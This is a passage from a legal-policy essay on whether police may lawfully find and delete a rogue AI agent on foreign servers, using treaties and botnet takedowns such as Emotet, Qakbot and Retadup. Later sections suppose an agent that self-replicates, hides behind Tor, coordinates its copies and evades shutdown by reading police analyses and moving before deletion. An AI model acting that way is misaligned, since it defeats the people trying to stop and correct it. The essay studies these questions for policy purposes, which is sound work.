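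Her analysis assumes a search that copies data and leaves the original intact. She sets aside tools that alter or destroy data because they raise further legal concerns. The FBI faced a criminal case just for copying Gorshkov's files. Police who deleted an AI agent from the same server would also have interfered with the machine.

### One warrant, many countries

Playpen was a child abuse website with more than 100,000 accounts. Visitors could reach it only through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays so that websites and police cannot see where it comes from. In early 2015 the FBI took over the site's server and kept it running for about two weeks. When visitors logged in, the site sent their computers code that looked up each machine's real internet address and reported it to the FBI. The FBI calls such code a network investigative technique.

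A single magistrate judge in Virginia authorised all of this in one warrant. Neither she nor the FBI could know which computers the code would run on. Kerr and Murphy recount in *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web* that it ran on more than a thousand computers in many countries and led to hundreds of arrests. Figures from a later court hearing were higher, at more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries.

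In *Searching Places Unknown* (2017), the law professor Ahmed Ghappour argues against such searches and calls the rule change then under way potentially "the largest expansion of extraterritorial enforcement jurisdiction in FBI history". Under customary international law, he notes, police may work in another state only with its consent. Investigators cannot ask for consent beforehand when a computer's location is hidden, and some of the computers will almost certainly be abroad. The searches may therefore violate other states' sovereignty, damage relations with them, and expose American officials to prosecution, as happened to Schuler. Ghappour also thinks American law leaves too much to ordinary investigators, because the constitutional warrant requirement does not cover foreigners' computers abroad and no statute requires senior officials to approve the searches.

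Orin Kerr and Sean Murphy replied that the conflict Ghappour feared had not happened. They knew of no government that had objected to the Playpen searches, and a presentation by Europol, the European Union's police agency, suggested that European and Australian police had taken part in the investigation. Australian investigators had likewise hacked visitors to another abuse site, reaching at least one computer in the United States, and American prosecutors used the results to bring charges. Kerr and Murphy also pointed out that Ghappour's examples of foreign protest, including the Schuler charge, did not involve computers whose locations were hidden.

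Kerr and Murphy also read the customary rule more narrowly. Its best-known American statement, in a 1987 legal restatement, predates the public internet, and every example given with it involved officials physically entering another country. The rule also presupposes that the police can work out which state to ask for consent. If it covered computers whose location is hidden, no state could lawfully look for the culprit, even if every state wanted the culprit found, because the police could not get consent until they had located the computer. Kerr and Murphy conclude that states accept such a search when it is necessary to find out which state's consent the police need for the next step.

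This is a strong argument for the search that locates a computer, but the evidence that states have accepted it as law is weaker than Kerr and Murphy suggest. Silence is poor evidence that a government believes a practice is lawful, and these governments had little reason to protest a search that gave them leads on child abusers in their own countries. Some may not have known that the FBI had searched machines in their territory. Kerr and Murphy concede in a footnote that states would be much more likely to object if the conduct was not a crime everywhere.

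The argument carries over to a rogue agent that hides behind Tor. Police could leave a file that the agent is likely to open, and the file could send back the machine's address. But once police learn that the address is in Kenya, the reason for acting without consent is gone, and Kerr and Murphy themselves say that police must then ask Kenya. Many copies would never be hidden at all, because anyone can look up an ordinary rented server's internet address and trace it to the hosting company.

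### The 2016 change to Rule 41

The Playpen warrant was also weak under American law. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let magistrate judges authorise searches only within their own districts, and most of the computers were elsewhere. In one appeal, Privacy International (2017), a London campaign group, argued that the warrant broke this rule by allowing searches abroad, and that such searches put foreign relations at risk. Many American courts found that the judge had exceeded her powers, but most let prosecutors use the evidence because the FBI had relied on the warrant in good faith.

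An amendment that took effect in December 2016 removed this problem for hidden computers. If someone has used technology to conceal where a computer or data is, the rule now lets a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred issue a warrant for remote access, inside or outside that district, according to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Hacking*. Another clause covers damaged computers in botnet cases.

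Daskal stresses that the change is narrow. When investigators know that a device is abroad, American judges still cannot issue a warrant to search it, and investigators are generally expected to ask the other government for help, even if it is unlikely to cooperate. Today's rule would therefore not have allowed a judge to issue the FBI a warrant to enter the machines in Chelyabinsk, because the FBI knew they were in Russia. An amendment to American court procedure also could not give anyone a right against Russia, since it governs only what American judges may authorize.

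Australian legislation draws a similar line. Daskal explains that Australian police need the foreign government's consent to access data held abroad, even if they have the device that connects to it, but not when they cannot reasonably find out where the data is. This supports Kerr and Murphy's view that the rule changes when the location is hidden, though two countries are too few to establish customary international law.

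### How the Budapest Convention works

Governments usually ask each other for help with computer crimes under the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. It had 82 parties after Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The United States, Japan and Germany are parties, but Russia is not and has long objected to the convention's provision on access to data across borders.

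Article 22 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over the treaty's offences when they are committed on its territory. According to the convention's explanatory report, this includes attacks by someone abroad on a computer in that territory. The same applies to offences a party's nationals commit elsewhere if the conduct is also a crime where it took place, though a party may opt out of this rule. When several parties claim jurisdiction over the same case, they must consult "where appropriate" about who should prosecute. The article sets no order of priority among them, and it covers prosecutions rather than action against the computers involved.

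Suppose that late on a Friday night Japanese police trace an attack on a hospital to a server in Frankfurt. Article 35 requires every party to keep a contact point open around the clock, so the Japanese contact can reach the German one immediately. The contact point gives technical advice and helps preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects. Article 35 does not require it to have the power to switch anything off.

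Article 29 lets Japan ask Germany to quickly preserve the data on the server while Japan prepares a formal request for it. Germany must then keep the data for at least 60 days. Germany generally may not require that the conduct be a crime in both countries before it preserves the data, although parties may reserve the right to require this for offences outside the treaty's own list. If Germany finds from the data that the traffic came through a provider in a third country, Article 30 requires it to give Japan enough information to identify that provider, which would help Japan follow a chain of copies. Preserving the data would not necessarily stop the agent, because a hosting company could copy the disk and leave the agent running. The treaty also refers to *stored* data, which clearly includes files on a disk and less clearly includes data in the working memory of a running machine.

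To obtain the data itself, Japan asks Germany under Article 31 to search the server, and German police then use their own powers. Article 19 requires each party to let its police, within its own territory, search a computer, extend the search to another computer in the same country that is lawfully accessible from the first, copy the data, and order someone who understands the system to help them. Police must also be able to "render inaccessible or remove" data. The explanatory report gives virus programs as an example of where this could be useful, and notes that removed data continues to exist. In the case of an agent, police would take the weights off the machine and keep a copy as evidence, which they would have to guard carefully.

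Article 19 of the Budapest Convention comes closest to permitting an agent's deletion, but it applies only within a state's own territory. If German police find that a server in Frankfurt controls another in Nairobi, they cannot extend the search there and must seek Kenya's cooperation under whatever arrangement the two countries have.

Formal requests are also slow. A 2014 assessment by the committee of the convention's parties found that answers commonly took six months to two years. Air and colleagues estimate that an agent can copy itself in an hour or less. Urgent requests can move much faster, but a procedure designed to collect evidence for a trial is poorly suited to an agent that may leave the server within days.

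### Access without asking, under Article 32

Article 32 is the only article of the convention that lets police reach data in another party's territory without asking its government. Paragraph (a) covers publicly available data, wherever it is. If an agent posts its plans on an open forum, police anywhere may read them. Paragraph (b) covers other data and requires lawful and voluntary consent from somebody with "lawful authority to disclose" it. For example, a woman in Osaka whose emails are on a server in Germany may let Japanese police read them on her laptop.

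Article 32 lets police "access" data under paragraph (a) and "access or receive" it under paragraph (b), but neither paragraph mentions removing, altering or disabling anything. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the same drafters included a power to remove data in Article 19 and limited it to a state's own territory. So even with valid consent, Article 32 would let Japanese police read an agent's files on a German server but not delete them.

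The convention does not forbid deletion either. The explanatory report says that the drafters could agree only on these two situations and that the convention neither authorises nor rules out others. Police who wanted to delete the agent would therefore still face the ban in customary international law on exercising state power abroad, so they would need the host state's consent or some exceptional ground.

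An account holder can delete her own files without a treaty, because a private customer doing so is not exercising state power. For example, a person in Japan who rented a server in Germany can log in and wipe it. The position is less clear if a police officer is telling her which files to remove.

### When the agent is the account holder

Consent is much harder to find when an agent opened the account itself. In 2014, the committee of the parties issued non-binding guidance on Article 32 that reflects how the parties read the treaty. Under the guidance, paragraph (b) applies only where police know that the data is in another party's territory. The committee assumed that the person consenting would normally be in the investigating state, and warned that many parties would object if foreign police directly approached someone on their soil. It also doubted that accepting a website's general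 terms counts as consent to a police search.

| Who might consent | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The agent | It is not a legal person and cannot have "lawful authority" over anything |
| A person whose name or bank card the agent used | They never controlled the account and may not know it exists |
| The developer from whom someone stole the weights | It may have rights in the model, but not in the account or the other files there |
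| The cloud company | It normally holds customers' data without owning or controlling it |
| The owner of a hijacked computer | They have authority over the machine, but foreign police would have to find them and approach them abroad |

The cloud company is the most practical candidate to give consent, but the guidance says service providers are unlikely to be able to consent validly to disclosing users' data, because they only hold it for others. That reasoning protects a customer, and here there may legally be no customer, since a contract with an agent acting for nobody may be void. Most hosting companies' terms also let them close an account opened with false details. After closing the account, the company could plausibly claim that the remaining files are under its own control and agree to hand them over. The guidance does not cover this situation, so a careful police force would want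 confirmation from the host state, and at that point it could ask that state to act itself.

A company can voluntarily switch off its own machine without relying on Article 32. If it will not, the investigating state may try to compel it to hand over data with a direct order, which raises different questions about the state's power over companies.

The owner of a hijacked computer in Germany could probably let the police look at everything on it, including the agent's files. But if there are 10,000 such owners, and most don't know their computers are infected, the police could not realistically get consent from each one.

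### Requests for help when nobody meant any harm

The convention's hacking offences, like those in American and British law, require a person to act intentionally, so they may not cover a break-in that no human intended. This hinders requests for help less than it might seem to.

Article 25 requires parties to help each other investigate the offences in the treaty and collect electronic evidence of any other crime. Many countries, including Japan and Germany, punish negligence that causes death or injury. If a patient in Osaka died because an agent had shut down the hospital's computers, Japanese police could investigate whoever had carelessly released or hosted it, and ask Germany for the evidence on a server there. If the law of the state receiving the request requires the conduct to be a crime there too, Article 25 does not require both countries to call the offence by the same name.

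Police can also ask for help while they still suspect that somebody stole the weights or released the agent deliberately. In most cases, that suspicion would probably be enough to get data preserved and a first server searched.

The convention gives the other state no duty to help if investigators conclude that no human committed an offence, or if the request comes from a regulator or an emergency response team with no criminal case. Even in a criminal case, the duty covers only help with investigations and evidence. Germany could remove the agent while seizing the data for Japan, but a request to stop the agent solely because it is dangerous fits the treaty poorly. Germany could still choose to act, because it needs only a power in German law, not a treaty, to use its police on its own territory.

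### The Second Protocol and the United Nations convention

Two newer treaties would speed up requests, but neither is in force. The first is a protocol to the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in May 2022. In November 2026 the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* listed 52 signatories and four ratifications. Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica have ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Japan becomes 2nd state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*.

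The protocol would let police ask a provider in another country directly for subscriber information, meaning who rented an account, and ask domain registrars who registered a web address. If the customer is an agent using a stolen identity, the name will be useless, but the payment details may lead to its other accounts. The protocol also speeds up requests between governments for subscriber information and for traffic data, which shows which machines communicated with each other. Traffic data would probably be more useful for finding copies of the agent.

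The protocol's emergency provisions fit the hospital case best. They apply when someone's life or safety is at significant and imminent risk, and let the contact points request stored data from providers in each other's countries without first making a formal request for legal assistance. The protocol also provides for joint investigation teams, so Japanese and German police could work on the same agent under agreed terms. These powers allow states only to obtain information, not to delete anything in another state, and they would bind only states that had ratified the protocol. If a fifth state ratified, Japan could soon use the protocol with Serbia, Hungary, Costa Rica and that state, but not with the United States or Germany, which have signed but not ratified it.

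The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach further, because it is open to every state and began as a Russian proposal. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, it had 96 signatories and three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have signed, but the United States has not. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* (2026), Russia planned to submit the convention to its parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026. A meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the convention, which Propp fears would give Russia another chance to seek more control over information online.

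Much of the UN convention follows the Budapest model. It requires states to establish intentional offences, create domestic powers to search for and remove data, provide for quick preservation of data, and maintain 24-hour contact points that can help provide data to avert an emergency. Assistance with electronic evidence extends to other serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Many negligence offences carry less than that, so a case in which nobody intended harm could be harder to bring under this treaty than under the Budapest Convention.

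The UN Convention against Cybercrime has no counterpart to Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, so it does not let police access data abroad on their own initiative, even with the consent of the person whose data it is. Under Article 5, nothing in the treaty entitles a state to perform functions in another state's territory that the other state reserves for its own authorities. If Russia and the United States both joined, the FBI could cite the treaty when asking for the files in Chelyabinsk, and Russia would have a duty to deal with the request. The FBI would still have no right to log in and take the files if Russia did not reply.

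## Police deletion of the Emotet malware in many countries

Neither the Budapest Convention nor the UN convention entitles police to delete anything from a computer in another country, but police have deleted botnet malware from such computers anyway. In 2021 Germany's federal police led the removal of Emotet from infected computers around the world, apparently without asking most of the states where those computers were. No government is known to have protested. If their silence means that states accept such deletions as lawful, a state could cite the Emotet operation as a precedent for deleting a rogue AI agent.

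### How police take over a botnet

Malware on an infected computer regularly contacts a command server, which the botnet's operators use to send instructions, and carries out whatever instructions it receives. Computers infected with Emotet did this about every fifteen minutes, and those infected with Qakbot, a botnet that served ransomware gangs, did it every one to four minutes. Police who control the server the malware contacts can therefore reach all the infected computers without breaking into each one.

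A takeover usually has three steps:

1. Police find and seize the command servers. Operators make this harder by adding layers. Emotet's infected machines first contacted hacked websites belonging to strangers, which passed the messages on to two further layers of servers that the operators rented.
2. They redirect the infected machines to a server of their own, often called a sinkhole. They can take over the address that the malware calls, or give the malware a new list of servers and new encryption keys so that the operators can no longer communicate with it. The sinkhole records each machine's address so that somebody can warn the owner.
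3. They send a command or a file. A stop command makes the malware idle, sometimes only until the computer restarts. A delete command removes it, if the authors built one in. If they did not, police can send an uninstaller disguised as an update.

When police send an infected computer new keys, a new server list or an uninstaller, they alter software on a stranger's machine, which may be in another country, such as Peru. Seizing a rented command server mainly affects the criminals, and taking over an address changes nothing on the infected machines.

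### American operations from Coreflood to Qakbot

The FBI first sent commands to a botnet's victims in April 2011. Coreflood, which stole passwords and bank details, had infected more than two million computers. A federal court in Connecticut let the government replace five command servers, take over 29 domain names, and send a stop command to infected computers in the United States only. The substitute server sent the command to each infected machine that contacted it, and had to send it again whenever the machine restarted. In about ten days the number of calls from American machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. The FBI later deleted Coreflood from some machines, but only with written consent. It sent about 19,000 delete commands to computers at roughly two dozen organisations.

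The 2016 amendment to Rule 41 has a clause for botnets as well as its rule for hidden computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that the Justice Department asked for a change in 2013 because a large botnet might require simultaneous warrants in all 94 federal districts. The clause lets one judge issue a warrant that covers them all. It applies to investigations of intentional damage to computers, where the machines "have been damaged without authorization and are located in five or more districts". These are American districts, so the clause gives the FBI no authority over machines abroad.

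The clause also covers searching, seizing and copying, but does not mention deleting. To justify deletion, prosecutors treat the malware as evidence or as a tool of the crime, so that removing it counts as part of seizing it. Lubin and Joao Marinotti called using the rule for mass clean-ups without consent a dramatically expansive interpretation.

The FBI used the clause this way in April 2021. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return and run commands. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Hafnium. A judge in Texas let the FBI copy the shells and delete them by sending a command through each shell. The computers' owners had not agreed. CyberScoop's *DOJ’s Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go to disarm botnets* quotes the Justice Department's figure of "hundreds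 of vulnerable computers in the United States", though Rosenberg writes of thousands. This order also covered no computers abroad. The FBI did not repair the flaws in Exchange, so the same hackers could have come back.

Qakbot was much larger. When the US Department of Justice (2023) applied for a warrant in Los Angeles in August 2023, it counted about 700,000 infected computers worldwide, including 200,000 in the United States. Records on an administrator's computer linked the botnet to about $58 million in ransoms over a year and a half. The FBI had obtained the botnet's encryption keys. It planned to contact the first layer of servers, which were victims' computers with an extra relay module, and have them replace that module with one the FBI had written. The new module would lock out the administrators and send all traffic to an FBI server. When ordinary infected computers connected,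 that server would send them a command to download an uninstaller.

The warrant covered only "victim computers located in the United States", but the same application states that computers "throughout the world" would download the FBI's file, which means up to half a million machines abroad. The application gives no legal ground for changing those machines. An American judge had no power to supply one, and the application could succeed without it. The first layer of relay machines is harder to justify, because the FBI planned to contact every one of them and install its module, without waiting for them to connect, though it believed that only some were in the United States. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Latvia and the United Kingdom took part in the operation and presumably agreed to what happened on their territory. Nothing published shows that other countries agreed.

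### The seizure of Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. It usually arrived in a Word document attached to an email, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who often installed ransomware. One infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses. Another forced the city of Frankfurt to shut down its network, according to Rosenberg. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred servers across the world, which the operators had set up to survive takedown attempts.

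Bertram (2022), who was a prosecutor in the Frankfurt office that ran the German case, explains in *Gefangen im Netz* how it began. Investigators learned of a server in Brazil that was distributing malware connected with Emotet and had publicly readable log files. The logs pointed to a machine in Germany, which the police put under surveillance. That machine was a dead end, but they found others by analysing the malware.

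The operators kept changing their servers, so an order listing particular machines would soon have been out of date. Bertram describes a "hybrid" order that combined seizure with technical measures and extended to systems the police had not yet discovered. Her office sent formal requests for help with servers in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, which it drafted with prosecutors and police in those countries. A new law allowed the Dutch police to hack.

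On 26 January 2021 Germany and the Netherlands acted against Emotet together with Ukraine, Lithuania, France, Britain, Canada and the United States. German police seized 17 servers in Germany, according to the blog BornCity, and police in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request. Ukrainian investigators searched the premises of a suspect and two witnesses.

According to the Dutch police, two of Emotet's three main servers were in the Netherlands. Police then replaced the malware on seized servers with their own file, which infected machines downloaded at their next scheduled update. The file changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with ones the police controlled, so the operators could no longer communicate with those machines.

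The US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) includes an FBI affidavit, dated 22 February, that explains the American part of the operation. The application was the operation's fourth and, like the others, covered only computers in the United States. According to the affidavit, "foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" had replaced the malware on an overseas server, and American computers then downloaded the new file from that server. The FBI sought the warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that it and the foreign police were working as a "joint venture".

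That caution concerned the Fourth Amendment to the American constitution, which courts can apply to a search by foreign police if American agents were closely enough involved. The affidavit does not discuss whether international law allows foreign police to alter computers in the United States. It did not need to, because the United States had in practice consented. The FBI was cooperating with the foreign police, and the Justice Department had asked a judge to approve the result.

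The other governments in the operation had presumably consented as well, but there is no sign that most of the remaining countries with infected machines did. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that FBI staff notified authorities in more than 50 countries, but the notice was about hosting companies there whose addresses Emotet had compromised. Telling a government about a compromised server is also different from asking it to let police change software on its citizens' computers.

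The file reached fewer computers than the headlines suggested. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, but this was a cumulative count over almost ten months. More than 45,000 appeared to be in the United States and still infected, but only about 2,000 American machines had received the file by 19 February. A computer could receive it only if it was switched on and could contact the right server. By mid-April the police had redirected more than 50,000 machines worldwide.

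### The deletion of 25 April

The police file also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports, citing the security company Malwarebytes, that the file deleted the Windows service that ran Emotet and the registry entry that started it at login, tried and failed to move the malware's file to another folder, and then closed. By Bertram's account, all of Emotet's processes ended and could not restart, but the criminals' original file stayed on each machine in quarantine.

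Rosenberg thought it unclear which states took part, but named Germany and the United States and considered the Netherlands likely. A Europol spokesperson told SearchSecurity that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) led the action and that Europol was not involved.

The BKA described the operation as evidence gathering. It said it had to identify the infected systems to seize evidence and to let the owners clean their computers. To do this, it made the malware contact a police server instead of the criminals'. This reasonably explains the redirection in January, but it explains the uninstallation poorly, because malware that has stopped running no longer contacts the police server. The three-month delay left time to collect evidence first, but that does not explain why a power to collect evidence should include a power to uninstall the malware afterwards.

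Rosenberg quotes the head of the BKA as admitting that there was "no legal basis for a complete cleanup of the infected systems" under the BKA's existing powers to avert danger. Rosenberg takes the quotation from Sven Herpig and Dennis-Kenji Kipke's article "German Emotet takedown in the legal gray zone". interface's *Transatlantic Cyber Forum Policy Debates* dates the article to 30 March 2021, so he made the admission before the timer ran out. Herpig and Kipke objected that the police were using general powers to justify a serious intrusion into people's computers. A bill that reached the Bundestag in 2026 would give the federal police clear powers to read, delete and alter dangerous data, which suggests that the government also saw a gap.

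The BKA chief was talking about German law. A state can act without authority under its own law and still not breach another state's sovereignty, just as a valid domestic warrant does not make a search abroad lawful. But it would be odd for Germany to claim a right under international law to clean computers in Brazil when the BKA chief doubted that German law let him fully clean computers in Germany.

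Emotet was spreading again by November 2021. The deletion had cleaned the machines it reached, but some of the people behind Emotet were still free and could infect other machines.

### France and the Retadup worm

France had gone at least as far two years earlier. Retadup was a worm that used infected computers mainly to generate cryptocurrency for its operators. The Czech antivirus company Avast found a design flaw that let a command server make the malware delete itself by sending a particular reply, without running any new code on the victim's computer. Most of the command servers were in France, so Avast proposed this method to the French Gendarmerie, a police force with its own cybercrime unit.

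With a prosecutor's approval, the Gendarmerie replaced the main command server with a disinfection server in July 2019. When infected machines contacted it, the new server sent a reply that made Retadup destroy itself. At France's request, the FBI took down the part of the infrastructure that was in the United States. The operation removed more than 850,000 infections, most of them in Latin America, with Peru the worst affected.

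France could seize the server because it was on French territory, and it asked the United States to deal with the American servers. It is not known to have asked Peru or any other Latin American country about the infected computers. The Retadup operation changed far more machines abroad than the Emotet operation did, but it was less intrusive in that the police added no software to them and left nothing running afterwards.

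### Whether these operations have made customary law

For these operations to have made customary law, states must accept them as lawful as well as carry them out. There is clearly some practice. For machines abroad, though, the record is thinner than a list of famous takedowns suggests:

| Operation | Machines altered abroad | Published legal ground for altering them |
|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | None under the stop order | None needed |
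| Retadup, 2019 | Most of 850,000 | A French prosecutor's approval |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | None | None needed |
| Emotet, 2021 | An unknown share of more than 50,000 | German evidence-gathering powers |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Up to 500,000 | None |

The two American operations limited to machines in the United States set no precedent for acting abroad. If anything, they count slightly against it, since the FBI sent the Coreflood command only to American machines when it could have sent it to the others too.

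One could argue that the other three operations were domestic too, because the police changed a server in a country that had agreed, and the infected machines fetched the file or reply themselves. On this view, France did not act in Peru. The argument has some force for Retadup, but the police knew and intended that their reply would change computers abroad. The American warrants also count against it. In its Qakbot application, the FBI treated a download from its server as a search of the victim's computer, at that computer's location. By the same reasoning, a download by a computer in Lima would be a search in Peru.

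The lack of protest is the main evidence that states accept these operations as lawful. Under the usual test, set out in the UN International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a failure to react can show acceptance if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The first condition is at least partly met, because the police announced their successes publicly, but few governments would have known how many computers in their country were involved.

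The second condition is much more doubtful, because states may simply be tolerating deletions that help them. As with the Playpen searches, governments had little reason to complain. Foreign police had removed a criminal program from computers whose owners did not want it, and no damage came to light. Russia did react when the FBI copied files from Chelyabinsk, but the FBI was collecting evidence against Russian citizens.

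The acting states' own statements help even less. Rosenberg argues that the "consistent vagueness" of the German, Dutch, American and Europol statements shows that they doubted the operation was legal, at home and internationally. He is right that they explained very little, but police also have ordinary reasons to be vague. In the Qakbot application, the FBI asked to delay telling owners because the administrators might destroy evidence or flee. Rosenberg also overstates the secrecy around Emotet. The BKA announced the quarantine on 27 January, Malwarebytes wrote about the police file the same month, and the BKA later gave the figure of 50,000 machines.

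The two clearest signs of doubt, the BKA chief's admission and the FBI's "abundance of caution", concern domestic law, so they do not show that Germany or the United States thought it was breaking international law. But a new customary rule requires states to claim a right, and none of the acting states has publicly claimed one to delete malware from computers in countries that have not consented. The German research institute SWP wrote in 2023 that the legal and political powers for active cyber defence in the European Union "remain ill-defined".

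The same police forces asked permission for some parts of these operations. Germany sent formal requests before anyone touched the command servers in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, and France turned to the FBI for the servers in the United States. This agrees with the *Tallinn Manual*, whose experts thought that taking over a botnet's command servers in another state without its consent breaches that state's sovereignty. Police skipped requests only for the victims' computers, which were too numerous and scattered for individual requests. Even this exception may not be settled practice, since French authorities later asked each country's permission before cleaning up the PlugX malware.

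States have tolerated the removal of plainly criminal malware from ordinary victims' computers when the removal was harmless and used the malware's own channel. They have not yet recognized a legal right to remove it.

### Rosenberg's proposals and the case for the operations

Rosenberg has three main worries about such operations. A government could use the precedent to "clean" dissidents' computers. Secretly loading and deleting files may infringe the owners' right to privacy. Although he knows of no damage from the Emotet or Exchange operations, a file that works on most computers could break one with an unusual configuration. He proposes three changes, either through the Budapest Convention or in a new treaty.

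Rosenberg's first proposal would let a state enforce its law abroad against cyber operations that have substantial effects on its territory. This would have given Germany a claim to act against Emotet almost anywhere, but it would also give Russia or China a claim to act against anything they considered harmful at home. Rosenberg recognizes this danger and offers his second proposal to offset it.

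That proposal is a "least intrusive means" test. Before entering computers in another state, or any private computer without consent, a state would have to show that its aim was legitimate and that no gentler method would work about as well. Rosenberg thinks a takedown of a fast-spreading botnet would probably pass, while an attack on opposition media in another country would fail. The weakness is that each state would apply the test to itself first, and a government that hacks its critics will not admit that they are only critics.

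The test is still useful for comparing operations. Coreflood's stop command and the consent forms were gentler than the Emotet uninstaller. A more recent comparison is Operation Endgame, a series of takedowns that Germany began with six other countries in May 2024 (German Federal Ministry of the Interior, *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success*, 2024). In a later phase, the German information security office supported the redirection of infected machines to inform their owners and help them clean up, according to Euro Security's *BKA*. Warnings leave the choice with owners, many of whom never read them.

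Rosenberg's third proposal is a committee to hear complaints from individuals whose rights an operation has violated, once they have tried their own country's courts. It would help somebody whose computer the police had broken, especially if every police force involved denied responsibility. He admits that powerful states tend to stay out of such arrangements, as the United States has with the complaints procedure of the main UN treaty on civil rights. But he expects that other countries in a joint operation would still be answerable.

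The argument for the operations is that botnets do harm and their victims can do little about them. CyberScoop quotes April Falcon Doss, who compares the malware to armed bombs planted on private property across several American states. If the owners could not easily find the bombs, she argues, the FBI would be justified in entering to disarm them. Shoba Pillay, a former federal prosecutor, thinks a court warrant resolves the privacy objection, but she still asks whether it is "a bridge too far" for the government to delete things from private computers.

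Doss's comparison works well inside one country, but it does not explain why French police may disarm a bomb in Peru without telling Peru. It also does not fit the April deletion, because the January action had already made the infections harmless, as the BKA itself had said. Redirecting the machines dealt with the emergency, and the uninstallation three months later was closer to cleanup. By Rosenberg's test, the January redirection is easier to defend than the April deletion, even though he describes the deletion as much more effective.

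### Where an agent differs from a botnet

Police removed Emotet through the update mechanism its developers had built. The malware fetched updates from a server and installed whatever it received, as long as the encryption was correct. A rogue agent may have no such channel and no delete command, because a copy that holds its own weights and decides its own next step does not need a command server.

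The nearest parallel is a botnet with no central server. Kelihos, which the FBI disrupted in 2017, consisted of tens of thousands of infected computers that passed instructions among themselves. The FBI fed new routing information into the network until the machines communicated only with an FBI server, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Police might be able to use a similar method against an agent whose copies coordinate. OpenAI's agents shared an improvised message board in July 2026, and police who took over such a board could post an instruction to shut down. But the Kelihos machines were following fixed code, whereas an agent might obey the message, ignore it or recognise it as a trick, and the police could not be sure beforehand which it would do.

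Without a shared channel, police would have to go through the hosting company, use a stolen or guessed password, or exploit a security flaw. Using a password or a flaw means breaking into a particular machine in a particular country. Police could then no longer argue that the machine contacted them first, and the operation would resemble the FBI's search in Chelyabinsk much more than the Retadup operation.

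An agent may also run on servers it rents. The botnet precedents hardly apply there, because they concern people who did not know their computers were infected and could not easily fix them. A hosting company can switch its server off in minutes once somebody persuades or orders it to. The botnet clause of Rule 41 would probably not apply either, because a rented server has not been "damaged without authorization". American police could still get an ordinary warrant for a server in the United States.

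The precedents are closer for an agent on hijacked private computers, such as the German ones in the six-country case. Deleting the agent still carries a risk that deleting Emotet did not, because many people legitimately download open-weight models, while nobody keeps Emotet on purpose. If the agent uses one of these models, its weights may be identical to a copy the computer's owner wants to keep, and an uninstaller that recognises the weights alone could delete both. The FBI tested its Qakbot files and checked their source code to make sure they would not affect other software. Such checks are harder when the agent writes and changes its own tools.

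The biggest practical difference between Emotet and a rogue AI agent is that the agent may react to the operation. The police left their file on infected computers for up to three months before it uninstalled Emotet, and security researchers could examine it in the meantime. Unlike Emotet, an agent with internet access could read their analysis, and its copies could move to other machines before the uninstall date. The file also took more than three weeks to reach about 2,000 American computers, which is far too slow for an agent that copies itself within the hour.

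Police would therefore want to remove as many copies as possible at the same time and without warning, which leaves little time to ask each host state for consent. They would also be breaking into machines, possibly with tools they could not fully test. A government that did not mind French police removing a cryptocurrency worm from its citizens' computers might well object to such an operation.

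## The PlugX clean-up, which asked each country for permission

In 2024 French authorities helped remove another worm, PlugX, from computers in several countries, but only in those that had agreed. The Gendarmerie took part, though it is not known to have asked Latin American governments for permission before its Retadup clean-up. The PlugX operation gives a rough idea of how long it takes to get consent and how many machines stay infected without it.

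### An abandoned server for seven dollars

PlugX lets its operators control other people's computers and steal files. Espionage groups linked to China have used it since at least 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda released a version that spreads through USB flash drives, so it can reach computers with no internet connection. An infected drive seems to contain only a shortcut with the drive's name. When someone clicks the shortcut, the drive's real contents open in a new window and the malware copies itself to the computer. It then checks every 30 seconds for another drive to infect.

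Every copy of this version contacted the same fixed internet address. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos had already described the worm's connection to that server and reported outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. On 21 September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia found that nothing was answering at the address and took it over for $7. According to SecurityWeek, the operators had probably abandoned the server because the worm had spread too far for them to manage.

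Sekoia expected a few thousand victims, but over six months it saw connections from about 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. About 15 countries had over 80% of the infections, and The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* lists Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia first among them.

Sekoia could now send commands to all these machines. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) explains that the malware encrypted its messages with a two-part key. One part was written into the malware, where anyone could find it, and the server supplied the other. An infected computer had no way to check that the server was genuine. The botnet was still dangerous without its operators, because anyone who later obtained the server's address, or could intercept traffic to it, could have taken over the same machines.

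### Two ways to remove the worm

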